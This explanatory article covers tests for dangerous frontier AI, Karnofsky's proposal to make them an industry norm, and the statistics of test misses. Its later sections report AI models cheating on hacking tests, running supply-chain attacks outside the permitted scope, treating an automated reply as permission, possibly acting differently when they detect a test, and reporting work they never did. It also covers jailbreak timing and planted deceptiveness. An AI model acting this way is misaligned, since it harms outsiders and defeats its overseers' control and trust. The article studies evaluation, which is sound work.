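# Tests for dangerous AI systems and how they could become an industry norm

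## What the proposal says

A dangerousness test gives evidence on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause severe harm, and has a stated result that counts as a warning. For example, a tester might ask a system how to make a biological weapon and judge how detailed and accurate the answer is. One proposal in AI governance would make such testing standard across the industry without waiting for governments. Researchers would develop tests that work, and the leading companies would promise to act on the results. Companies founded later would do the same, because engineers and investors would otherwise avoid them.

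The proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He published it in December 2022 and returned to it several times over the next three years, and his emphasis changed in ways that affect how to interpret his claims.

### The basic terms

The tests are meant for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A committee paper of the California State Assembly describes them more loosely, as advanced AI that "can perform a broad range of functions". A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, but it is just as capable as it was. A start-up catching up with the frontier may therefore build a model that would have worried testers a few years earlier.

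A safety policy is a document in which a company publishes its tests, its thresholds (the results at which it will change what it does) and its planned responses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks. The first version dates from September 2023. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has chapters on regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix on how the company's commitments depend on its competitors. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework.

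Such a document is a form of self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, as opposed to regulation proper, which a state writes and enforces. A norm is a practice without legal force that companies follow because others expect it and react when it is missing. One company can regulate itself while no norm exists, if nobody thinks worse of its rivals for doing nothing. The norm begins when others expect a company without a safety policy to explain why it has none. Soft pressure creates that expectation through influence without legal force, such as refusing a job, withholding money or criticising in public.

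### Karnofsky's wording

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where one mine could endanger them all. A developer may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or may hold back and see a less careful rival cause one. One of the solutions Karnofsky suggested was global monitoring, which would let careful companies and governments detect and stop every dangerous project. The proposal is his sketch of how the world might establish such monitoring.

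The proposal starts with humanity developing "a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous". The leading companies then commit not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous according to such a test. New AI companies feel soft pressure to do the same, since "refusing to do so is off-putting to potential employees, investors, etc." Governments eventually put similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties. Finally, states watch for dangerous projects at home and abroad, and try to stop them with sanctions or harsher means.

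The employees and investors in this passage are people deciding whether to join or fund a company, and the companies they deter are new ones. The passage does not cover a leading company's existing staff or shareholders. Karnofsky did add, however, that a leading company, once committed, would find it hard to go back even if some of its people wanted to. His example was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. That kind of promise is easier to keep track of, because a company already knows its own purposes but has to run a test to learn whether a general-purpose model could help a stranger make a weapon.

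In 2023 Karnofsky used a deliberately crude example to explain why the leading companies would go first. Suppose a voluntary standard covers AI systems that seem able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It bars a company with such a system from releasing it, or training a much larger one, until outside specialists have tried to break into the company's computers and the company has publicly explained why it believes the system behaves as intended. Several leading companies sign up. Some believe in the standard, while others expect regulation anyway and want practice with a version they can live with, or are thinking of their public image. From then on, a company that has not signed looks odd and has more trouble attracting talent and customers. Karnofsky granted that companies could evade such a standard by picking a lenient auditor, but he thought it would still change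 their behaviour.

Karnofsky described the idea in its most general form in July 2023, in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By then, "standards and monitoring" was one of four parts of his playbook for AI risk, along with research on making AI systems behave as intended, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. He called it the least developed of the four. Its core was a set of tests combined with a framework under which dangerous AI is neither trained nor deployed. The framework could be law, self-regulation or an informal norm.

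Under Karnofsky's proposal, a company that finds early signs of danger in one model does not build a bigger one. This is how a ban on training could apply even though a company has to train a system before it can test it. The scheme depends on warning signs appearing while a model is still too weak to do the damage itself, and on companies scaling up in steps small enough to catch them. It is the origin of what the field calls if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a system can do X, we will not train or release it without protection Y".

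Karnofsky also expected the arrangement to direct money toward safety. If a company cannot sell a system until it passes, passing becomes very valuable, and making systems safe stops being something that people do "out of the goodness of their heart, or just for a salary". He pointed to large drug companies, which have become expert at clinical trials and at documenting safety because the US Food and Drug Administration requires it. He added that the tests must catch danger where it exists, since otherwise companies will spend the money on getting better at passing tests. The drug comparison is also imperfect, because the law can stop a company from selling a drug that fails its trials, while under a voluntary norm a company that fails decides for itself whether to hold the product back. The incentive is therefore only as strong as the reaction of the people watching.

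Wiblin asked whether such a system needs every company to take part, given that Meta's AI leadership seemed much less worried than its rivals. Karnofsky thought it could start with some of the leading companies, and others might join later under peer pressure, as food companies had in campaigns for farm animals. He was willing to include an exception for when a competitor is close behind. He also doubted that anyone was ready to prescribe exact practices, and suggested that each company first outline its own tests. Even if the leaders ran tests for a few years, nobody joined them and they then gave up, he saw some value in the attempt, because their priorities would have been different in the meantime.

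### Later versions, and Karnofsky's own position

Karnofsky's January 2024 version of the proposal, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, has four steps: teams develop tests; testing becomes common for cutting-edge systems; results that reveal risk trigger required protections; and, ideally, an international regime enforces the rules. This version does not mention employees or investors. It says testing might become common through regulation, voluntary action or industry standards, but not which of these Karnofsky expected. He did not think company self-enforcement was "good enough in the long run", but thought it a good way to try out and improve policies.

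By the end of that year, he was warning that premature pressure to follow voluntary standards was a danger, as was premature regulation. His paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, described the management of AI risks as still in its infancy and the main risks as poorly understood. This weakens the original idea, because soft pressure is useful only if the people applying it know what to ask for. An engineer who turns down a job because a company skipped a worthless test does not make anyone safer.

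In July 2025 Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy playing an important part. He still thought recruitment could help, because a company that attracts good people through its reputation for responsibility puts pressure on its competitors to earn the same reputation. In 2022 he saw the voluntary norm as a stage on the way to enforcement, and by 2025 he valued company policies partly as prototypes that regulators could borrow from.

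Karnofsky has a personal stake in the norm. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and in 2024 he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic himself about six months before the 2025 interview, in which he told 80,000 Hours that much of his work concerned the company's safety policy and that he was "not exactly a neutral party". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, names him as the lead on the version of that policy that Anthropic released in February 2026. The norm would bind his employer, which also stands to gain if engineers prefer careful companies. Outsiders can check most of his argument against what companies, workers and funders have done. His interests are a reason to want that check before accepting his account of how well the mechanism works, though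 not a reason to reject the argument.

### A start-up before its first large training run

An imaginary start-up has thirty staff, enough money for one large training run and a contract for the chips. Without a norm of testing for danger, its founders test whether the model is good enough to sell, and release it. One of them may worry about misuse and propose a dangerousness test. But nobody outside the company has asked for one, and if the result is bad, the company alone pays for the delay.

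With the norm in place, people ask a company about safety earlier. An engineer with two other offers asks to see the safety policy before she signs. A venture fund asks which tests the company will use and what result would make it stop a training run. Instead of inventing their own tests, the founders adopt the ones that larger companies use and try them on a small trial model. One test shows that the model gives usable help with a dangerous virus, so the founders delay the large training run for two months while they build protections.

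Suppose the protections take two months and each month of delay costs $5 million, for a total of $10 million. The founders could skip the tests and turn to investors who don't require them, but those investors demand a larger share of the company, which costs the founders the equivalent of $15 million. Testing is then $5 million cheaper, so self-interest is enough reason for the founders to choose it. If the protections took six months, the delay would cost $30 million and the founders would save $15 million by skipping the tests. Soft pressure makes skipping the tests more expensive but doesn't forbid it, so a company that stands to gain enough can still skip them.

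### The chain of premises

The full proposal, extended to include current staff and existing investors, depends on seven premises and a hope about law.

1. Researchers can build workable tests. If they cannot, a pass means nothing and all the pressure that follows pushes companies towards an empty ritual.
2. Companies can share the tests. If each uses its own, it can choose those that its models pass, and nobody can compare the results.
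3. Someone can check the results. Without a check, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at no expense.
4. Employees press for testing. If skilled people go wherever the pay or the technology is best, a company loses no talent by leaving the tests out.
5. Investors press for it too. If they do not, months spent on testing simply make a company slower than its rivals and harder to fund.
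6. New companies follow. If they stay outside, the restraint of the older companies leaves the dangerous system for somebody else to build.
7. The practice holds when it costs money. If it gives way, companies will run tests as long as the results are harmless and drop them at the first expensive warning.
8. Law may follow. If it never does, a company that cares nothing for its reputation remains free to ignore the whole arrangement.

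A chain of premises like this can be weaker than it looks. If each of the seven premises before law has, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. Employees and investors can partly substitute for each other, and if pressure from either group is enough, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. The premises are not really independent, however. Job applicants can easily ask about a test that outsiders can easily check, so several of the later premises would become more likely if the tests succeeded and less likely if they failed.

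The multiplication also treats each premise as either true or false, but Karnofsky does not. He wrote that even "dramatically weaker setups" than a full international regime could help a lot. On that view, a norm that covers four of six companies, with mediocre tests and patchy checking, would still give some early warning. Partial success helps less with the premises about tests and cost. A mediocre test can miss the one ability that matters, and a practice that companies abandon when acting on a warning becomes expensive fails in the situation they adopted it for.

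## What a test for dangerousness measures

The proposal's first premise is that researchers can build workable tests, which depends on what the tests have to measure. A dangerousness test has four parts: an AI system in a stated set-up, a set of tasks, a rule for scoring the results, and a result that counts as a warning. The set-up includes the tools the system can use, how much computing power it may use on each task, and whether its safeguards are on.

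An ordinary benchmark has tasks and a score, but no result that counts as a warning. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. People can use that score to compare models, but they can't tell from it whether to worry. The benchmark becomes a dangerousness test once someone states, with reasons, that any score above 60 per cent is a warning. A system fails when its result counts as a warning, so a system that does well enough on a test of hacking skill fails it.

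### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures the most a system can do, so testers usually switch off its protections and give it the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. A behaviour test measures what a system tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a system stop misuse or harm, so testers leave them on and try to get past them.

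Suppose a company sells a model to laboratories as a research assistant. In the capability test, novices attempt a harmless piece of laboratory work that is about as hard as part of making a weapon. Five per cent succeed without the assistant, and 30 per cent succeed with it when its protections are off. The company had set its warning level at 15 per cent, so the assistant fails. It passes the behaviour test because it stays within its instructions in all 10,000 ordinary jobs. It also passes the safeguard test, in which hired specialists spend 500 hours trying to get dangerous help from the protected version and find no reliable way to do it.

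A simple calculation shows why the company needs more than one of these results. Let N be the number of people who try to misuse the assistant in a year, g the chance that the protections fail, and u how much the assistant's help raises an attacker's chance of success. The expected number of additional attacks a year is N × g × u. If N is 100, g is 1 per cent and u is 2 percentage points, the expected number is 0.02, or one attack every fifty years. But if a thief copies the model and runs it without protections, g becomes 1 and the expected number rises to two a year. The company could reasonably sell the assistant, but it would have to guard the model's files very well. Capability tests help to estimate u and safeguard tests help to estimate g. Neither helps to estimate N or the damage each attack would do.

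The behaviour test matters for harms that start with the system itself, because these need no attacker. Suppose the company retrains the assistant so that it no longer has the dangerous knowledge, but in two of every hundred jobs the new version reports experiments it never ran. It now passes the capability test and fails the behaviour test. If someone then finds a way to get past its refusals in ten minutes, it fails the safeguard test too, although it now has little dangerous help to give an attacker.

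Companies already publish all three kinds of result for a single model. OpenAI did so in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. On capability, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. On behaviour, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. On safeguards, the share of attacks using malicious instructions hidden in outside material that Astra resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. Astra therefore failed on capability but improved on behaviour and safeguards, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

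Testers often measure safeguards by the effort an attacker needs to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how long its specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The specialists still got past the protections of every system they tested. Several hours of work might put off a curious teenager but not a criminal group, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the attacker is.

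### Why training compute is not a test

Training compute is the number of calculations a company performs to train a model. It serves as a proxy for danger because it is easy to measure and tends to rise as danger does. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. A company can estimate this number before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, so compute is an easy way to decide which models deserve testing.

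Training compute is a poor substitute for a test of dangerousness. Two companies can use the same amount of compute and produce models of different ability, because one has better data or methods. Compute also doesn't reflect safeguards, which a company can add or remove after training.

Ability can change a lot even within one model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did markedly better than the version AISI had tested in April. AISI concluded that jumps in ability do not always require a new model. It also found that recent models do better at hacking tasks when they can use more computing power on each attempt. Training compute does not reflect this improvement, because the extra computing happens after training.

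### Building a test from a threat model

Test builders start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to a particular harm. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) works through one about chemical and biological weapons. The attacker has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use one. A model that advises as well as a human expert could give that expertise to anyone who wants to use such a weapon.

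Next, the builders look for the hardest steps, the ones where most attackers would fail without help. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice's chances of getting through them are 90, 80, 5, 10 and 70 per cent. The chance of completing all five is the product of these, about 0.25 per cent. A model that makes the three easy steps certain raises the overall chance only to 0.5 per cent. A model that only improves the third step, from 5 to 50 per cent, raises the overall chance tenfold, to 2.5 per cent. A test made up of the easy steps could therefore give a model a high score for help that adds little to an attacker's chance of success.

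The third job is to find tasks that stand for those steps. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, with and without the model, which is out of the question. Karnofsky suggests laboratory work of similar difficulty on something safe, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. He calls the hardest practical tests "limit evals". They are slow and expensive, but they give the builders of cheaper tests a target. If passing the limit eval requires being able to answer certain written questions, then a model that cannot answer them is not yet dangerous in that way. But a model may answer every question and still be useless to someone doing the laboratory work. Cheap tests can therefore give reassurance while models are weak, but they stop being informative once models pass them.

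*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved its hacking tests from public puzzles to custom-built simulated networks, partly because its risk modelling required something more realistic. A puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many in sequence.

An all-or-nothing scoring rule is easy to apply, but it gives zero both to a model that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last. Partial credit can give earlier warning. On one of AISI's simulated attacks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average without reaching the end, and within months another model had completed the whole attack.

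The builders then choose a threshold, which depends on how much harm people will tolerate and on what the model can do. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He acknowledged that in-depth public threat models did not yet exist and that judgement would always play a large part. A suitable threshold can also change because of safeguards outside the model. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers well enough, for example, the same advice from a model would be less dangerous.

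### Tripwires and if-then commitments

The last step is to fix a consequence in advance, as an if-then commitment. In one of Karnofsky's examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure that customers cannot easily get such help from it.

Karnofsky calls the ability that triggers such a commitment a tripwire. Nobody can observe a tripwire, such as "able to guide a novice through making a weapon", directly. A company can observe a test result, such as "30 per cent of novices completed the stand-in task", and compare it with a threshold. Deciding whether the result shows that the model has the ability takes judgement, because a model may pass a controlled test and still add little to the danger outside it. Karnofsky argues that once a model does well on the hardest practical test, the company has no feasible way left to show that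 the model lacks the ability. It should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it, and act accordingly.

His sketch lists six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and raising a moderately funded state programme to the level of top experts. Two concern hacking: raising such a state's abilities to those of the leading intelligence services, and finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating AI research.

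For each candidate, Karnofsky asks whether the threat model is plausible, whether the damage could be very large, whether the ability might appear fairly soon, and whether its description is clear enough to guide a test. He also requires that the protections be difficult, because if a quick, cheap measure removes a risk, a company can adopt it without an elaborate promise. If-then commitments are for protections that take a long time to prepare, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

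Critics can object that companies are making promises about thresholds that nobody has properly justified, and Karnofsky concedes much of this. He notes that company policies had presented their tripwires without explaining how they arrived at them, and he calls his own list a sketch that further analysis might overturn. But he argues that companies should not wait for a full analysis before planning protections, since they were not waiting for one before building more powerful systems. This is a good reason to publish rough thresholds early, though it does not make them more accurate.

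OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company applies such a promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an investigation in which the model found and combined flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI concluded from this that Astra met the company's Critical threshold. The threshold is defined in words, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence fitted it. Its conclusion meant that it had to put safeguards in place against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI also introduced behaviour tests that such a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it, so the if-then form now covers behaviour as well as capability.

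### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the one Karnofsky had described. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

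The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

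Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The comparison is very imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. The success rate with AI help could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (95 per cent confidence interval).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
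|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

The other results are more favourable to the models. People with AI help did better at growing cells. The difference was statistically significant among regular attenders, but fell just short of the usual standard across all participants (P = 0.059). When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also combined all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

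Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using a statistical model, they estimated the effect on the core sequence at about 1.3-fold. An effect of that size would add, on average, fewer than two successes in a group of 77, which the trial could easily miss. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but a modest effect remains possible and could matter if enough people tried.

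The trial also gives a reason to distrust written tests as proxies. The participants used models that did very well on biology questions, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, which novices could not easily notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

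The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not establish where a threshold should lie, and the researchers point out that experts have not agreed on how much help for a novice is enough to matter.

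### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model works towards a goal without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the company's network and has to take over the whole network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

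In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version's lead over the earlier one could be chance. If the two versions were equally able and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of a real improvement because no model had solved it before.

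These results show that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside. The networks had no active defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and began building harder ranges.

AISI spent five months on one of these, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra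 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy partly resolves the doubt AISI had raised in April, because this network was hardened, but other doubts remain. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders and responding. Unlike most companies' networks, it was small and used no cloud services. AISI also gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, AISI thinks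 the models could do better with bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide, so these results are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

The ranges help to estimate u in the earlier formula, the help an attacker would get from an unprotected model. Customers get a protected model, and measuring how easily they could get around its protections requires a safeguard test. The ranges also quickly become too easy. Two models have now solved Zero Energy every time, so it can no longer show which of them is better at hacking, or whether their successors have improved.

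### A test of attacks outside the permitted area

Capability tests sometimes produce evidence about behaviour by accident. AISI counts a model as cheating when it pursues a task's goal by doing something prohibited or outside the task's scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found in July that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. Successful cheating would make a model look more skilled than it is, so AISI staff read the records of each run before it publishes a capability result, and those records also show what the model does when it is stuck.

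In September 2026 AISI published a test for that tendency. It gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated hacking exercise before the model's public release, with the filters against harmful hacking switched off. The simulation included software outside the scope of the exercise, and AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack on it, meaning an attack that reaches victims through software they rely on. Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

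Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Proceeding without a real answer is a problem because companies increasingly leave AI systems to work for hours with nobody watching. The result therefore matters even though an engineer could call the exercise badly designed, since a human supervisor would have said no.

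Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra had received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it scored 29.2 per cent. That situation makes a model more likely to take shortcuts, so the score does not show how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The score also reflects both tendency and ability, because it counts completed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored lower partly because it was less able to complete one.

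AISI's result and OpenAI's finding that Astra misbehaved about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI's figure comes from a large sample of everyday coding work, and AISI's comes from a hacking exercise with the filters off. A model can behave better on average and worse in a rare, high-pressure situation, and for severe harm the rare situation may matter more. OpenAI cautioned in a later note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

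AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. This could bias the result either way, since a model might behave well because it detects a test or attack freely because it concludes that the environment isn't real. Events outside the simulation make the result harder to dismiss as an artefact. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during an AISI exercise that gave models live internet access, as OpenAI later confirmed. AISI says one possible cause is that it had not told the models how they could and could not use that access.

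AISI considers information from past incidents a valuable guide for designing these tests. This information helps testers find known failures in new models. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls spotting failures unseen in earlier models an "urgent and open technical question".

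## What makes such a test reasonable

Karnofsky's proposal begins with "a reasonable set of tests", which need not be perfect. A test is reasonable if its result gives a careful company good grounds to change its plans and is worth the cost and risk of running the test. Seven criteria follow from that definition.

| Criterion | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| It tracks the harm | A model scores well on written questions but gives novices little help in a laboratory |
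| It misses few dangerous systems | A company releases a dangerous model with a clean record |
| It raises few false alarms | Companies pay for delays that protect nobody, and stop believing the results |
| It is affordable | Small companies skip it, and large ones run it too few times |
| Others can repeat it | Nobody can tell a careful result from a lucky or dishonest one |
| It is safe to run | The test itself causes harm |
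| It stays informative as models improve | Every new model gets the same result |

Improving a test on one criterion often makes it worse on another. The laboratory trial with novices measured something closer to the real harm than a biology quiz does, but it took eight weeks and 153 people. Other teams can repeat a test only if its builders share the tasks, but a company can then train its models on them. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous systems but also delays more of the safe ones.

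According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but grant it after the user has gradually changed the context. Testing whole conversations would track the harm better. But a twenty-turn conversation needs twenty answers instead of one, and because no two conversations go the same way, another team has more trouble repeating the result. Similarly, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that broadening a test from one model to several AI agents working together adds many more sources of variation.

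A test can also overstate the danger to some organizations and understate it for others. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading too much into the Zero Energy result, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The same score may therefore exaggerate the danger to a well-defended bank and understate it for a small hospital.

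### Misses and false alarms

Suppose companies build 1,000 models, of which 100 (10 per cent) are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones, so 80 dangerous models and 45 safe ones fail. Of the 125 models that fail, 64 per cent are dangerous. The other 875 pass, and 20 of them, about 2.3 per cent, are dangerous.

These shares depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous, even if the test stays the same:

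| Dangerous among all models | Dangerous among failing models | Dangerous among passing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

If 1 per cent of models are dangerous, about one in seven models that fail the test is dangerous, and engineers may ignore the seventh warning after six false alarms. If 50 per cent are dangerous, almost every warning is correct, but more than one in six models that pass is dangerous. The share of dangerous models probably rises as models become more capable. If so, passing the same test is weaker evidence of safety with each generation.

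A company can reduce misses by requiring a model to pass two tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the share of dangerous models caught rises from 80 to 96 per cent, but the share of safe models that fail also rises, from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. Rerunning a failed test until the model passes has the opposite effect. A dangerous model with a 20 per cent chance of passing each time has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries. A company that publishes its threshold should therefore also publish how many tries it allows.

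Nobody knows these error rates for real dangerousness tests. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, researchers need models they already know are dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, pointed out that there were no such systems to study, and no past incidents to calculate frequencies from. A partial remedy, which Karnofsky recommended in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, is to create models with a known flaw, such as hidden deceptiveness, while they are too weak to do damage. Researchers can then count how many of the planted flaws a test finds. This count may overstate how well the test works, since a flaw that arises by itself could be harder to find than a planted one.

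### What zero successes prove

Testers often report that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task, or never misbehaved. How much that proves depends on the number of runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

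After 10 runs without a success, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 26 per cent. A model that succeeds about one time in four would still fail all ten runs in one test out of twenty. After 300 runs without a success, the bound is about 1 per cent. The research assistant in the previous section's invented example stayed within its instructions in all 10,000 jobs, but it could still exceed them in up to 3 of every 10,000.

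GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. If AISI gave it 12 attempts, as many as GPT-6.2 Astra had, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large company can easily afford. But showing that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs, which would cost about $500 million at the same price. Testers therefore have to look for rare misbehaviour with shorter, cheaper tasks, which may not produce the situations in which it occurs. The formula also applies to real use only if the runs resemble it. Otherwise, additional runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in the test.

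### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

Completing a dangerous task in a fair test shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or too few tools. The quality of a capability test therefore depends on elicitation, the field's name for the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a system's full ability.

An early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how hard it is to rule out a dangerous ability. ARC Evals, the group that later became the evaluation nonprofit METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. Karnofsky, who had advised the group, told Wiblin and Harris that the model could not, as far as the group could tell. But the group had not yet tried fine-tuning the model on the steps it did badly, a fairly cheap form of additional training that someone who stole the model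 could have tried.

Weak elicitation undermines a pass more than a fail. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent base rate, if hurried testers catch 60 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80, the share of passing models that are dangerous almost doubles, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The share of failing models that are dangerous drops only from 64 to 57 per cent.

Outside testers often have to hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its public release but received four, NPR reports. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the shorter time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

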